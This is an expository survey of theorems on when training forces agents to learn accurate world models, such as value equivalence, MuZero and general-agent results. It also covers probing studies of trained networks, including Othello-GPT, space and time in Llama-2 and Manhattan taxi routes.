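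So an agent deciding which forecasts to keep for a task it can practise can judge them by their usefulness instead of the ground truth. An observer who wants to know what a forecast is about still needs the ground truth. The bad Touch Left forecast, for example, was high near a wall on any side. An agent rewarded only for keeping away from walls could do very well with it, since it would back away at the right times. But anyone who concluded from this success that the forecast showed a wall on the left would often be wrong. Similarly, *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that even perfect decisions on a set of fair bets don't in general reveal an agent's full predictions.

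## When does training force a system to track the world? 2019–2026

An agent can do well at one task with a poor model of its surroundings, because many mistakes don't affect that task. Fewer mistakes are harmless if the agent must do well at many tasks, or keep doing well when its surroundings change. Since 2019, researchers have proved several theorems about when training allows a system to model the world inaccurately and when success requires accurate information about it.

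### Right about every value, wrong about every ride

Some agents plan with a learned model that predicts the reward and next state from a state and an action. Researchers usually train such a model to predict the next state as accurately as possible. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) objected that an agent with limited capacity shouldn't devote it to predictions that its planning never uses.

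Planning relies on a calculation known as the Bellman update:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma v(s')\right]$$

In state $s$, the agent's policy $\pi$ picks an action $a$, which leads to a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$. The function $v$ assigns each state a value, and $\gamma$ discounts the value of future states. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same expected value of $r + \gamma v(s')$ from every state, for every policy and function in those sets.

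Suppose a robot rides a lift to one of three floors. A charger on the top floor supplies 10 units of energy, one on the middle floor supplies 5, and the bottom floor has none. One lift always stops at the middle floor. Another stops at the top half the time and at the bottom half the time. Both lifts give the robot 5 units on average, so if it plans only for average energy, it could ride the second lift using a model of the first. The model would predict the average energy correctly even though it predicted the wrong floor on every ride.

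The mistake matters once the robot also has to deliver a parcel to the middle floor, because the first lift always gets it there and the second never does. Only one set of three probabilities gives both an average of 5 units and no chance of the middle floor, so a model that is right about both tasks must be right about the lift. Grimm and colleagues proved more generally that as we add policies and functions, the set of value-equivalent models shrinks until only the true one remains. In a world with 100 states and 4 actions, 4 suitable policies and 100 suitable functions are enough to determine every transition probability. Predictive state representations avoid the lift problem similarly, because they must predict the results of every possible test, not just one reward.

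The theorem starts from a list of states, such as the three floors. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) propose in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* that an agent's goals determine what its states are. If you only want to walk to the park, you can treat all routes there as the same, but if you also want coffee on the way, you have to separate the routes that pass your favourite café from those that don't. They conclude that for living creatures there is typically no ground-truth set of states to approximate. This is a reasonable account of which distinctions a walker makes, but whether a route passes the café doesn't depend on anyone's goals and can be checked on a street map.

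### What MuZero's model gets right

The best-known program with a model of this kind is DeepMind's MuZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes how MuZero turns its observations into a hidden state and predicts how possible actions would change that state. From the hidden states it predicts rewards, values and its own choice of action. Its training never requires it to predict the next observation. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) stresses that a value-equivalent model may leave out anything irrelevant to the task.

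He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether MuZero's model is value equivalent in practice. They trained 80 agents on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, two simple control tasks, and on the Atari game Breakout. The models predicted reward accurately over a few steps of MuZero's own play, but the errors grew over longer stretches and were larger for action sequences that MuZero was unlikely to choose. So the models were not fully value equivalent even for the policy that generated their training data.

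MuZero normally searches among actions that its policy favours. When He and colleagues removed this guidance, planning with the learned model still worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Planning with a perfect model did much better. The test was severe because they also replaced MuZero's value estimates with random play inside the model. In Lunar Lander this could mean looking 128 steps ahead with a model trained to look 10 steps ahead. Still, the test shows that MuZero can play well with a model that is reliable only near its usual behaviour, so an observer can't rely on that model to predict what would happen if MuZero did something unusual.

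The model also learns things that nobody trained it to predict. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) examined the model's hidden states on MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. These states preserved essential parts of the car's true dynamics, although in a curved and stretched form. This makes sense because predicting value well requires both the car's position and its speed, since how soon it will reach the top depends on them.

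*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) converted hidden states back into pictures. Go and Gomoku boards stayed recognisable for a few imagined moves but had blurred by the twentieth. In three Atari games, the displayed score tended to blur. The number on the screen usually has no effect on how to earn more points, so a model trained on value has little reason to keep it. (Small digits are also hard to reconstruct, so this is only weak support for that explanation.)

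### Two ways to describe the same photographs

Francesco Locatello and colleagues showed in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that a system trained without a task cannot find the objective factors behind its observations without further assumptions. Some researchers had hoped that such a system, given enough photographs of rooms, for instance, might learn one variable for the distance to the wall and another for the brightness of the lamp.

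Let $z_1$ be the distance and $z_2$ the brightness, both measured from their averages in standard deviations. Assume that they are independent and that each follows a bell curve. Now define

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

These two mixtures are also independent and follow the same bell curves. Any procedure that produces photographs from $z_1$ and $z_2$ can be rewritten to produce the same photographs from $u_1$ and $u_2$. A learner that models the photographs perfectly could therefore have learned either pair.

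| Room | $z_1$ (distance) | $z_2$ (brightness) | $u_1$ | $u_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant wall, average lamp | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Average wall, bright lamp | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

Neither mixture tracks distance. The first has the same value in both rooms, even though their walls are at different distances, and the second changes with the lamp. Locatello and colleagues proved that for two or more independent continuous factors, infinitely many such mixtures fit the observations equally well. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random starting point and the settings often mattered more than the method.

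No information has been lost. An experimenter who knows the true distances can recover them by adding $u_1$ and $u_2$ and dividing by $\sqrt2$. But the experimenter then chooses the variable, because the photographs do not determine it.

The theorem applies to a learner that only receives observations. When a robot rolls forward, it changes the distance $z_1$ but not the brightness $z_2$, while $u_1$ and $u_2$ both change. If the robot assumes that each of its actions affects as few factors as possible, it has a reason to prefer $z_1$ and $z_2$. Poincaré's moving observer had this kind of evidence, which a collection of photographs doesn't provide. The assumption about actions could still be wrong, for example if the robot's headlamp brightens whenever it moves.

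### When the floors change colour

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it makes nearly the best possible decision under a large set of changes to that environment. A causal model includes which things affect which, as well as how often they go together.

For example, suppose half the floors in a building have carpet. Nine in ten carpeted floors are dark, and so are one in ten bare floors. This could be because the owner buys mostly dark carpet, or because a decorator lays carpet mostly on floors that are already dark. The frequencies are the same either way. Now suppose someone dyes every floor dark, and that if there is a decorator, this happens before the decorator lays any carpet. Half the floors will still have carpet if the owner buys mostly dark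 carpet, but nine in ten will have it if the decorator picks floors by color.

A robot has to prepare for either carpet or bare floor, and earns 1 unit if it correctly prepares for carpet and 3 if it correctly prepares for bare floor. In the first building, preparing for carpet earns 0.5 units on average and preparing for bare floor earns 1.5. In the second, the figures are 0.9 and 0.3. A robot that chooses well in both buildings after the change must have some information about why dark floors and carpet went together. In their proof, Richens and Everitt vary the mixture of changes and note where the agent's best decision switches, which reveals the probabilities.

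The theorem assumes that the agent can take account of each change, and that its decision affects its payoff but not the other variables that matter. It also assumes a list of variables, such as "carpet" and "colour", because these are what the changes alter. The theorem does not apply to an agent whose training covered only one building.

### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

A year later, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) kept the environment fixed and varied the goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and the probabilities of moving between them never change. The agent can see which state it is in and can eventually reach any state from any other. A goal may be a sequence of steps, such as reaching the charger and then going to the door, or a choice between two such sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest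 sequence.

The agent must satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far it falls short of the best possible performance:

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{agent}) \geq (1-\delta)\max_{\pi}P(\text{success} \mid \pi)$$

If $\delta$ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 90 per cent of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time. When this holds for every goal up to depth $n$, an observer can recover each transition probability $p$ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

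$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

To see how, take a robot that tries to roll over a doorsill. It gets across with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays where it is. After each success, it returns to the sill. An observer who doesn't know the probability or how the robot works inside gives it this goal: *either* press a red button and then get across on at most $k$ of the next 10 tries, *or* press a green button and then get across on more than $k$. The button press only shows which half of the goal the robot is going for, so any two different actions would do.

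| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes | Chance of more than $k$ | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | Green |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | Green |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Red |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | Red |

The observer raises $k$ until the robot switches from green to red. The best possible robot switches at 8, which gives an estimate of 8/10, or 0.8. The robot doesn't have to make the 10 tries, because the observer needs only its first move.

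A worse robot gives a less precise estimate. With $\delta = 0.5$, it may still press green at 8, since 0.38 is more than half of 0.62. It can't press red at 7 or green at 9, because its chance of success would be less than half the best available. So it switches at 8 or 9, and the estimate is 0.8 or 0.9. The formula allows an error of up to 0.18 for these 10 tries, which make a goal of depth 21. With 1,000 tries, the limit falls to 0.018. But for rare events, the error can be large relative to the probability. If $p$ were 0.01, the limit for 10 tries would be about 0.045, more than four times $p$.

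The argument does not apply to short-sighted agents, whose goals must all come true on the next step, because they have no separate first move that could show which outcome they are betting on. If such an agent wants a door open and presses the red button, the observer learns only that red is at least as likely as green to open it. The chances might be 0.9 and 0.6, or 0.3 and 0.2. Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal short-sighted agent's choices put no limit on any transition probability, because any choice would be optimal if every action had the same effects, whatever those effects were. A short-sighted agent may still have an accurate model, but its success gives us no reason to think so.

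They tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error was about 0.16 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience, and about 0.03 for agents trained on 10,000 steps when the goals were long enough. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the regret bound the theorem assumes, so the method seems to work more widely than the theorem guarantees. However, the agents had learned an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover an existing model, not that agents without one tend to acquire one.

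Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Brooks, who thought intelligent behaviour was possible without a model of the world. The answer is only partial, because a table listing the right first move for every goal would also satisfy the theorem. Such a table contains the information in a world model, but it doesn't plan, and it needn't contain anything resembling a map. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show what an agent uses its model for, or support deeper claims about what the agent knows.

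They also point out that adapting to changed surroundings takes strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in unchanged surroundings. An agent can pursue any goal if it knows how likely each next state is. But it may still not know whether carpet affects colour or colour affects carpet, which it needs to know if somebody dyes the floors.

### Who supplies the states?

Richens and colleagues' procedure takes a state, an action and an outcome as inputs, and the goals use the same list of states, so the variables of the recovered model are given in advance. In the doorsill example, the observer has to specify "get across the sill" before the robot can reveal how likely that is. The theorem shows that a capable agent has learned how the given states lead to one another, but not that it discovered those states or divides up the world in the same way.

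The states don't have to be objective either. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state, so the states could be camera images. The recovered model would then give the chance that image 17 follows image 16 when the robot rolls forward. This would be an accurate subjective description, and expressing it in metres would require a conversion, as it does for a forecast of steps.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state. It holds even if every state looks the same. Suppose the robot at the doorsill is blind. To choose the right button, it must still know that it gets across 80 per cent of the time. It can then move at random, because it will eventually have made its 10 tries, and it may achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has.

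This is because the goals still refer to the true states. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to observations, the blind robot could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities, since it would observe the same thing whatever it did. The objective content therefore comes from the goals. To train a blind robot to bet correctly about the doorsill, someone who could see the doorsill would have to tell it whether it had succeeded. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz had made a similar complaint about networks trained to output their position.

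The extension also covers agents that choose at random, provided $\delta$ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that always tossed a coin between the two buttons would have a 50 per cent chance of success, which is at least half of the best possible chance, yet we could learn nothing from its choices. For agents that don't randomise, Cifuentes showed that simpler goals are enough, such as a run of successes or a run of failures. Our robot should prefer a bet on seven successes in a row (0.21) to a bet on one failure (0.20), but prefer the failure to eight successes (0.17). Those two choices alone place the probability between about 0.797 and 0.812.

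### Do different learners agree?

If enough tasks leave only one good model, systems trained separately should come to resemble each other. Minyoung Huh and colleagues conjectured in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks with different designs, trained on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One of their reasons is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, much as fewer models are value equivalent for many functions than for one.

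Huh and colleagues' main evidence came from comparing vision networks processing images with language models processing captions of those images. For each item, they listed its nearest neighbours inside each network and measured how much the lists overlapped. Better language models' lists overlapped more with those of vision networks, but the highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 means identical lists. They left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference between the networks. They also gave a mathematical argument for convergence, but it assumes that each kind of data preserves all the information about the underlying events, and a caption such as "a dog on a beach" clearly leaves some out.

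Rishi Jha and colleagues ran a harder test in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). They trained a program to translate one text model's vectors for passages into another's, without giving it any passage in both forms. The best translations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the correct vectors, where 1 means the same direction. This is strong evidence that the models arrange their vectors in similar ways. But all the models had learned from human writing, so the similarity may reflect the structure of what people write rather than that of the world.

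In 2026, Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that making networks wider or deeper can raise their similarity scores even without any real match. When they corrected for this by shuffling the items to measure the score expected by chance, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. Agreement about which items are neighbours remained, which supports a weaker form of the conjecture.

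Even perfect agreement between learners wouldn't establish what their representations mean. Two robots with the same wheels, trained on the same bare floor, will make identical forecasts, but an observer who interprets their representations as distances in metres will be wrong about both on carpet. Agreement is better evidence when the learners have different bodies and data, because they are less likely to share a mistake.

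### When one agent's variables translate into another's

John Wentworth and David Lorell gave exact conditions for agreement in *Natural Latents* (2025). They imagined two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables. Call the agents Alice and Bob, and divide the observations into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Alice's variable is sure to be a function of Bob's if two conditions hold:

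1. Anyone could work out the value of Alice's variable from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.
2. For anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable, $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$.

The proof starts by fixing the value of Bob's variable, which makes $X_1$ and $X_2$ independent. Anything computed from $X_1$ is then independent of anything computed from $X_2$. Alice's variable can be computed from either one alone, so it must be independent of itself. Only a constant is independent of itself, so Alice's variable has just one value for each value of Bob's.

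Suppose the two agents study a robot that makes a hundred trips across a room every morning and a hundred every afternoon. The room has either carpet or bare floor, and for a given floor, the slips on different trips are unrelated. Alice's hidden variable is the kind of floor, which either the morning's or the afternoon's step counts are enough to reveal. Bob has never heard of carpet, but he has a variable that fully explains why the morning counts resemble the afternoon counts. His variable must therefore distinguish the two floors.

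Bob's variable could also be the complete record of the morning's trips, which trivially meets the second condition. Alice's variable would then be a function of his, but not vice versa. Translation in both directions is certain if both variables meet both conditions, and Wentworth and Lorell call such variables natural latents. They also proved that the translation nearly works if the conditions nearly hold, which matters because a hundred slippery trips on bare floor could very occasionally look like carpet.

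Of these results, this one comes closest to explaining how agents could arrive at public terms without a trainer supplying them. Neither agent needs the word "carpet" or a list of possible floors. But the theorem assumes that the agents already agree in their predictions and that someone has divided the observations into suitable parts. It doesn't cover a variable that affects only one part, such as the robot's exact position on its third morning trip. It also doesn't supply units, so converting either variable to metres still requires a metre rule.

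### Conditions and guarantees

| Result | Conditions | What follows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value equivalence, few tasks (Grimm and colleagues) | The model gives correct updates for some policies and functions | Correct updates for those policies and functions, and for combinations of them | Where actions lead |
| Value equivalence, enough tasks (Grimm and colleagues) | The updates are correct for enough independent policies and functions | The true transition probabilities | Which states to use |
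| Non-identifiability (Locatello and colleagues) | Observations only; independent continuous factors | No guarantee of finding the true factors | Which mixture of factors the learner has |
| Adapting to change (Richens and Everitt) | Near-optimal decisions under many changes to listed variables | An approximate causal model | Whether the agent would have chosen those variables |
| Many goals (Richens and colleagues) | A regret bound for long goals; fully visible states | Approximate transition probabilities, which an observer can recover from choices | How the agent stores or uses them; rare events |
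| Short-sighted goals (Richens and colleagues) | Optimal choices for the next step only | No limit on any transition probability | Whether the agent has a model |
| Limited senses (Cifuentes) | A regret bound with $\delta$ below one half; goals about true states | Approximate transition probabilities | What follows from goals about observations |
| Convergence (Huh and colleagues) | Large networks, many tasks, varied data | A conjecture, with some support for shared neighbours | Whether the shared structure belongs to the world or to the data |
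| Natural latents (Wentworth and Lorell) | The same predictions; both conditions hold for both variables | Each agent's variable is a function of the other's | Units, and whether a trained network has such variables |

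## Reading objective quantities out of trained networks, 2022–2026

A theorem can guarantee that a capable agent has some information about the world, but it can't show what a particular network has learned, or in what form. To find out, researchers record a network's internal activity and train a probe to read an objective quantity from it. An accurate reading can still mislead them, for much the same reason that the forecast of 20 steps could.

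Most of the networks researchers have studied in this way are transformers, the type behind today's language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, such as words or the moves of a game, and learns to predict the next one. It processes the sequence in layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations.

### Training and checking a probe

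Suppose we want to read the distance to the wall from the robot's network. We put the robot in many places, measure the distance with a tape, and record the activations of one layer each time. A linear probe estimates the distance as a weighted sum of the activations,

$$\hat d = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \cdots + w_nx_n + b$$

and training chooses the weights and the constant $b$ that make its errors as small as possible. The robot's network doesn't change while this happens. We then test the probe in new places. A non-linear probe replaces the weighted sum with a small network of its own, so it can also multiply activations together.

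A high score shows that someone can calculate the distance from the activations. Before saying that the network tracks distance, we need to ask three more questions:

1. Could the probe have learned the answers by itself, using the activations only to identify the input?
2. If we change the internal variable, does the network's behaviour change as the reading predicts?
3. Does the reading hold outside the conditions in which we trained the probe?

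The carpet example shows why the last question matters. A probe trained only on bare floor may have learned only how to convert steps to metres on bare floor.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to answer the first question. They probed an early language model, ELMo, for parts of speech. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. ELMo could not have learned these labels from English text, so a probe can get them right only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

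| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe gained only 0.1 points over the linear one on the real task, but 21.6 points on the random labels. Its score of 97.3 per cent is therefore poor evidence about how ELMo represents grammar. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 per cent against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

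The control also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that in real tagging, whether "love" is a noun or a verb depends on the sentence, whereas the control gives it the same label every time and so rewards pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the assumption that success on random labels must be due to the probe alone. It tested a probe that scored 74 per cent on random labels, which made the probe look unselective, although other tests had suggested the opposite.

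Researchers still use control tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents them as a baseline. The best ones target a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes on two newer language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, predicted whether transplanting an internal state from a chain of reasoning would succeed. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting only a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states from the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.26 for Qwen, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

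### Black and white, or mine and yours

The best-known case of reading an objective state from a network concerns the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input listed only the names of the squares played, in order, and did not state that there was a board, that C4 is below B4, or that the discs had colours.

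After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on data that excluded one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's top prediction was illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20 per cent, not much better than their roughly 27 per cent on an untrained copy of the network. Non-linear probes had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent on the trained network but about 25 per cent on the untrained copy, so the probes had not learned the rules of Othello on their own. The researchers concluded that the network represented the board, but not in any simple linear form.

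In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a linear representation of the board in the same network by changing the labels. They trained linear probes to classify discs as "mine" (belonging to the player whose turn it is) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent), instead of "black" or "white".

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy, Li and colleagues | Best accuracy, Nanda and colleagues |
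|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 79.6% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | Not tested | 99.6% |

To see why the labels matter so much, let $m$ be 1 for a disc labelled "mine" and −1 for one labelled "yours", and let $t$ be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc's colour is then $c = mt$, where 1 means black and −1 means white.

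| Turn | Disc | $m$ | $t$ | Colour, $c = mt$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black's | Mine | 1 | 1 | 1 (black) |
| Black's | Yours | −1 | 1 | −1 (white) |
| White's | Mine | 1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White's | Yours | −1 | −1 | 1 (black) |

No weighted sum $am + bt + d$ can separate the colours. Its values in the two black rows add up to $2d$, and so do its values in the two white rows, so it can't be positive in both black rows and negative in both white rows. A linear probe for black and white can therefore do little more than find the empty squares. Li and colleagues report that always guessing "empty" is wrong 47 per cent of the time. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed black or white at random for the rest would be correct about 76.5 per cent of the time, which is close to what the linear probes scored.

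So the network had the information about black and white all along, but represented it in different terms from the experimenters'. The non-linear probe converted between the two by doing the multiplication, just as an experimenter who knows the kind of floor converts the robot's forecast of steps into metres. The more computation a probe can do, the less its success shows about the form in which the network holds the information.

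Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. In hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are the sensible terms for Othello discs, because the rules are the same for both players once the colours are swapped. A network that uses these terms needs only one way of finding legal moves, much as Pengi needed only one rule for whichever bee it was attacking. An umpire can check which discs belong to the player about to move as easily as which discs are black, so the mismatch was between two public descriptions of the board, one of them relative to the player.

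They also describe a hypothetical network that computes the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between them. We could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared. The second description may suit the network better because the law of gravity uses the square, although a surveyor, who measures distances, would prefer the first.

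### Changing a disc inside the network

Both teams also tested whether Othello-GPT uses the information that the probes read. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the output of their non-linear probe showed that one disc had changed colour, then ran the rest of the network. They took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the altered board, and counted every wrong or missing move. Over 1,000 positions, the network made an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edit also worked on boards that no legal game could reach, where it reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

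Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations. The network made 0.10 errors, against a baseline of 2.72. When they erased a disc instead, it made 0.02 errors, against a baseline of 2.73. This is good evidence that the network uses information about the board to choose its moves.

The edits don't show which description the network uses, because within a single turn, changing a disc from black to white is the same as changing it from "mine" to "yours", or the reverse. Both descriptions therefore predict the same moves. The evidence for "mine" and "yours" is that the probe is simple and that some parts of the network attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's.

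The board also doesn't explain everything the network does. From about halfway through a game, Othello-GPT often had the correct legal moves in a layer before the first one where a probe could read the whole board correctly. By then most squares are full, and Nanda and colleagues suggest that a simpler rule may be enough to find legal moves. Their edits still worked late in the game, so the network may use both the board and the simpler rule.

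### Places and dates in a language model

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) searched the Llama-2 family of language models for maps much larger than Othello's 64-square board. They fed the models tens of thousands of names, such as "Caspian Sea", "Fenway Park" and "Cleopatra", and trained linear probes to read latitude, longitude or a date from the activations at the end of each name. The table gives results for the largest model.

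| What the probe reads | $R^2$ | Error, similar items in training | Error, whole block held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Places in the United States | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Places in New York City | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Release of songs, films and books | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Publication of news headlines | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

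$R^2$ is the share of the variation in the true values that the probe accounts for. Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that an $R^2$ of 0.91 for the whole world might not mean the model contains a map. The model might represent only which country each place is in. The probe could then learn each country's latitude from its training examples and put every place at the centre of its country, so the map would be in the probe rather than the model.

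A probe that recovered only each place's country could score very well at predicting latitude. Suppose half the places are in a country centred on 40° north and half in one centred on 60° north, with a standard deviation of 3° within each country. The difference between the countries contributes a variance of 100 and the spread within them a variance of 9, so predicting the mean latitude of each place's country would give an $R^2$ of 100/109, or about 0.92.

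Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving every place in one country out of a probe's training data, then using the probe to locate those places. They did the same with states, boroughs, centuries, decades and years. For each item, they measured error as the fraction of items that the probe put closer to the item's true position than it put the item itself, so guessing gives 0.5. For places around the world, leaving out a country more than doubled the error, but it stayed well below 0.5. The probes tended to put an unseen country in the right direction from the others, but in the wrong place. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has learned some geography and that the probe memorises how to convert it to degrees of latitude and longitude.

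They admit that the model might instead represent a hierarchy of regions. A probe trained without any places in Portugal could still locate them roughly if the model represented "southern Europe". For New York, the held-out error was close to guessing, so there is little reason to think the model has a map of that city. The probes for dates did much better, since leaving out a whole century or decade made hardly any difference.

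It is harder to tell whether the model uses these quantities. Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons whose activity rose or fell with place or date. They set one of these neurons to different values while the smallest model completed a sentence about when a song, film or book was written, and the decade it predicted changed. This is direct evidence that the neuron affects the model's answers about dates, although they showed it for only three works.

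The evidence for places is weaker. The researchers switched off two neurons that varied with location and listed the ten phrases whose next word became hardest for the model to predict. For one neuron, most of these phrases described local climates. For the other, they included "one of the oldest cities in", which should end with "Europe". These neurons matter for some sentences about places, but a neuron that detected only whether a place is in Europe could have the same effect on that phrase without representing latitude.

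Gurnee and Tegmark call the neurons very strong evidence that the model uses spatial and temporal features, but say they have "barely scratched the surface" of how it uses them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue that many different descriptions of the world may be readable from the same activations, and that a probe can't show which one the model relies on. This general objection applies to the $R^2$ of 0.91, but much less to the experiment on dates, which changed the model's answers.

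### A taxi driver's map of Manhattan

In an earlier paper, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) found networks that passed the usual tests but failed harder ones. They built a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They wrote journeys across it as sequences giving the origin, the destination and then a list of compass directions, and trained transformers to predict the next direction. Some of the transformers learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and some from random walks.

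The usual test is whether the network's top prediction is a legal move. Vafa and colleagues used a simple game to show that a program can do well on this test while ignoring the board. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all the columns are full. A program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

They therefore looked at longer continuations. If two routes reach the same intersection with the same destination ahead, the same continuations are legal after both. Their compression score measures how well the network's output follows this rule. If two routes lead to different situations, some continuations are legal after only one of them, and the recall score for distinction measures what fraction of these the network identifies. A perfect map would score 1 on both.

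They also tested the networks with detours. At each turn, with some probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it had ranked lowest.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction | Valid journeys, 10% detours | Valid journeys, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% | 0% |
| Altered lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% | 0% |
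| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 51% |

Without detours, the first network produced valid journeys 99 per cent of the time, and almost all of them were the shortest possible, but it failed almost completely when one turn in ten was a detour. The probe's 91 per cent score did not reveal this weakness, because the probe was trained and tested on ordinary journeys. The probe could read the network's position, but that did not mean the network could find its way from anywhere.

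Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the street map implied by the random-walk network's journeys. They started with the true intersections and added false streets only when a journey required one. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. When they added errors to correct journeys at the same rate as the network made them, the map looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional random errors don't explain the distortion. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the true street map.

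The result was similar for language models of the time. GPT-4, released in 2023, solved every puzzle about who was sitting where, but its compression score was only 0.21. This doesn't show how current models would do.

### A good map and a lost driver

Other researchers kept using the taxi test, sometimes to check whether a new training method produced more coherent maps, as *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) did. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that networks with more layers did substantially better. It also changed the journeys in the test so that they required no more planning than those in training, because a network with a good map might still produce impossible routes if it planned badly.

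Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, argued that the random-walk network did have a good map. They found a direction in its activations for almost every intersection, and from these directions they could recover exactly which turns were legal at 99.4 per cent of intersections. When they edited the network's position to put the taxi at an intersection next to its destination, the network's next turn completed the journey on at least one attempt for 99.3 per cent of the intersections they could test.

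To check the streets, they put the taxi at an intersection, gave the network a turn, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6 per cent of streets and in the top five for 93.3 per cent. They call the map "highly faithful", which is a little generous on this measure, since the top-ranked intersection was wrong for almost a quarter of the streets.

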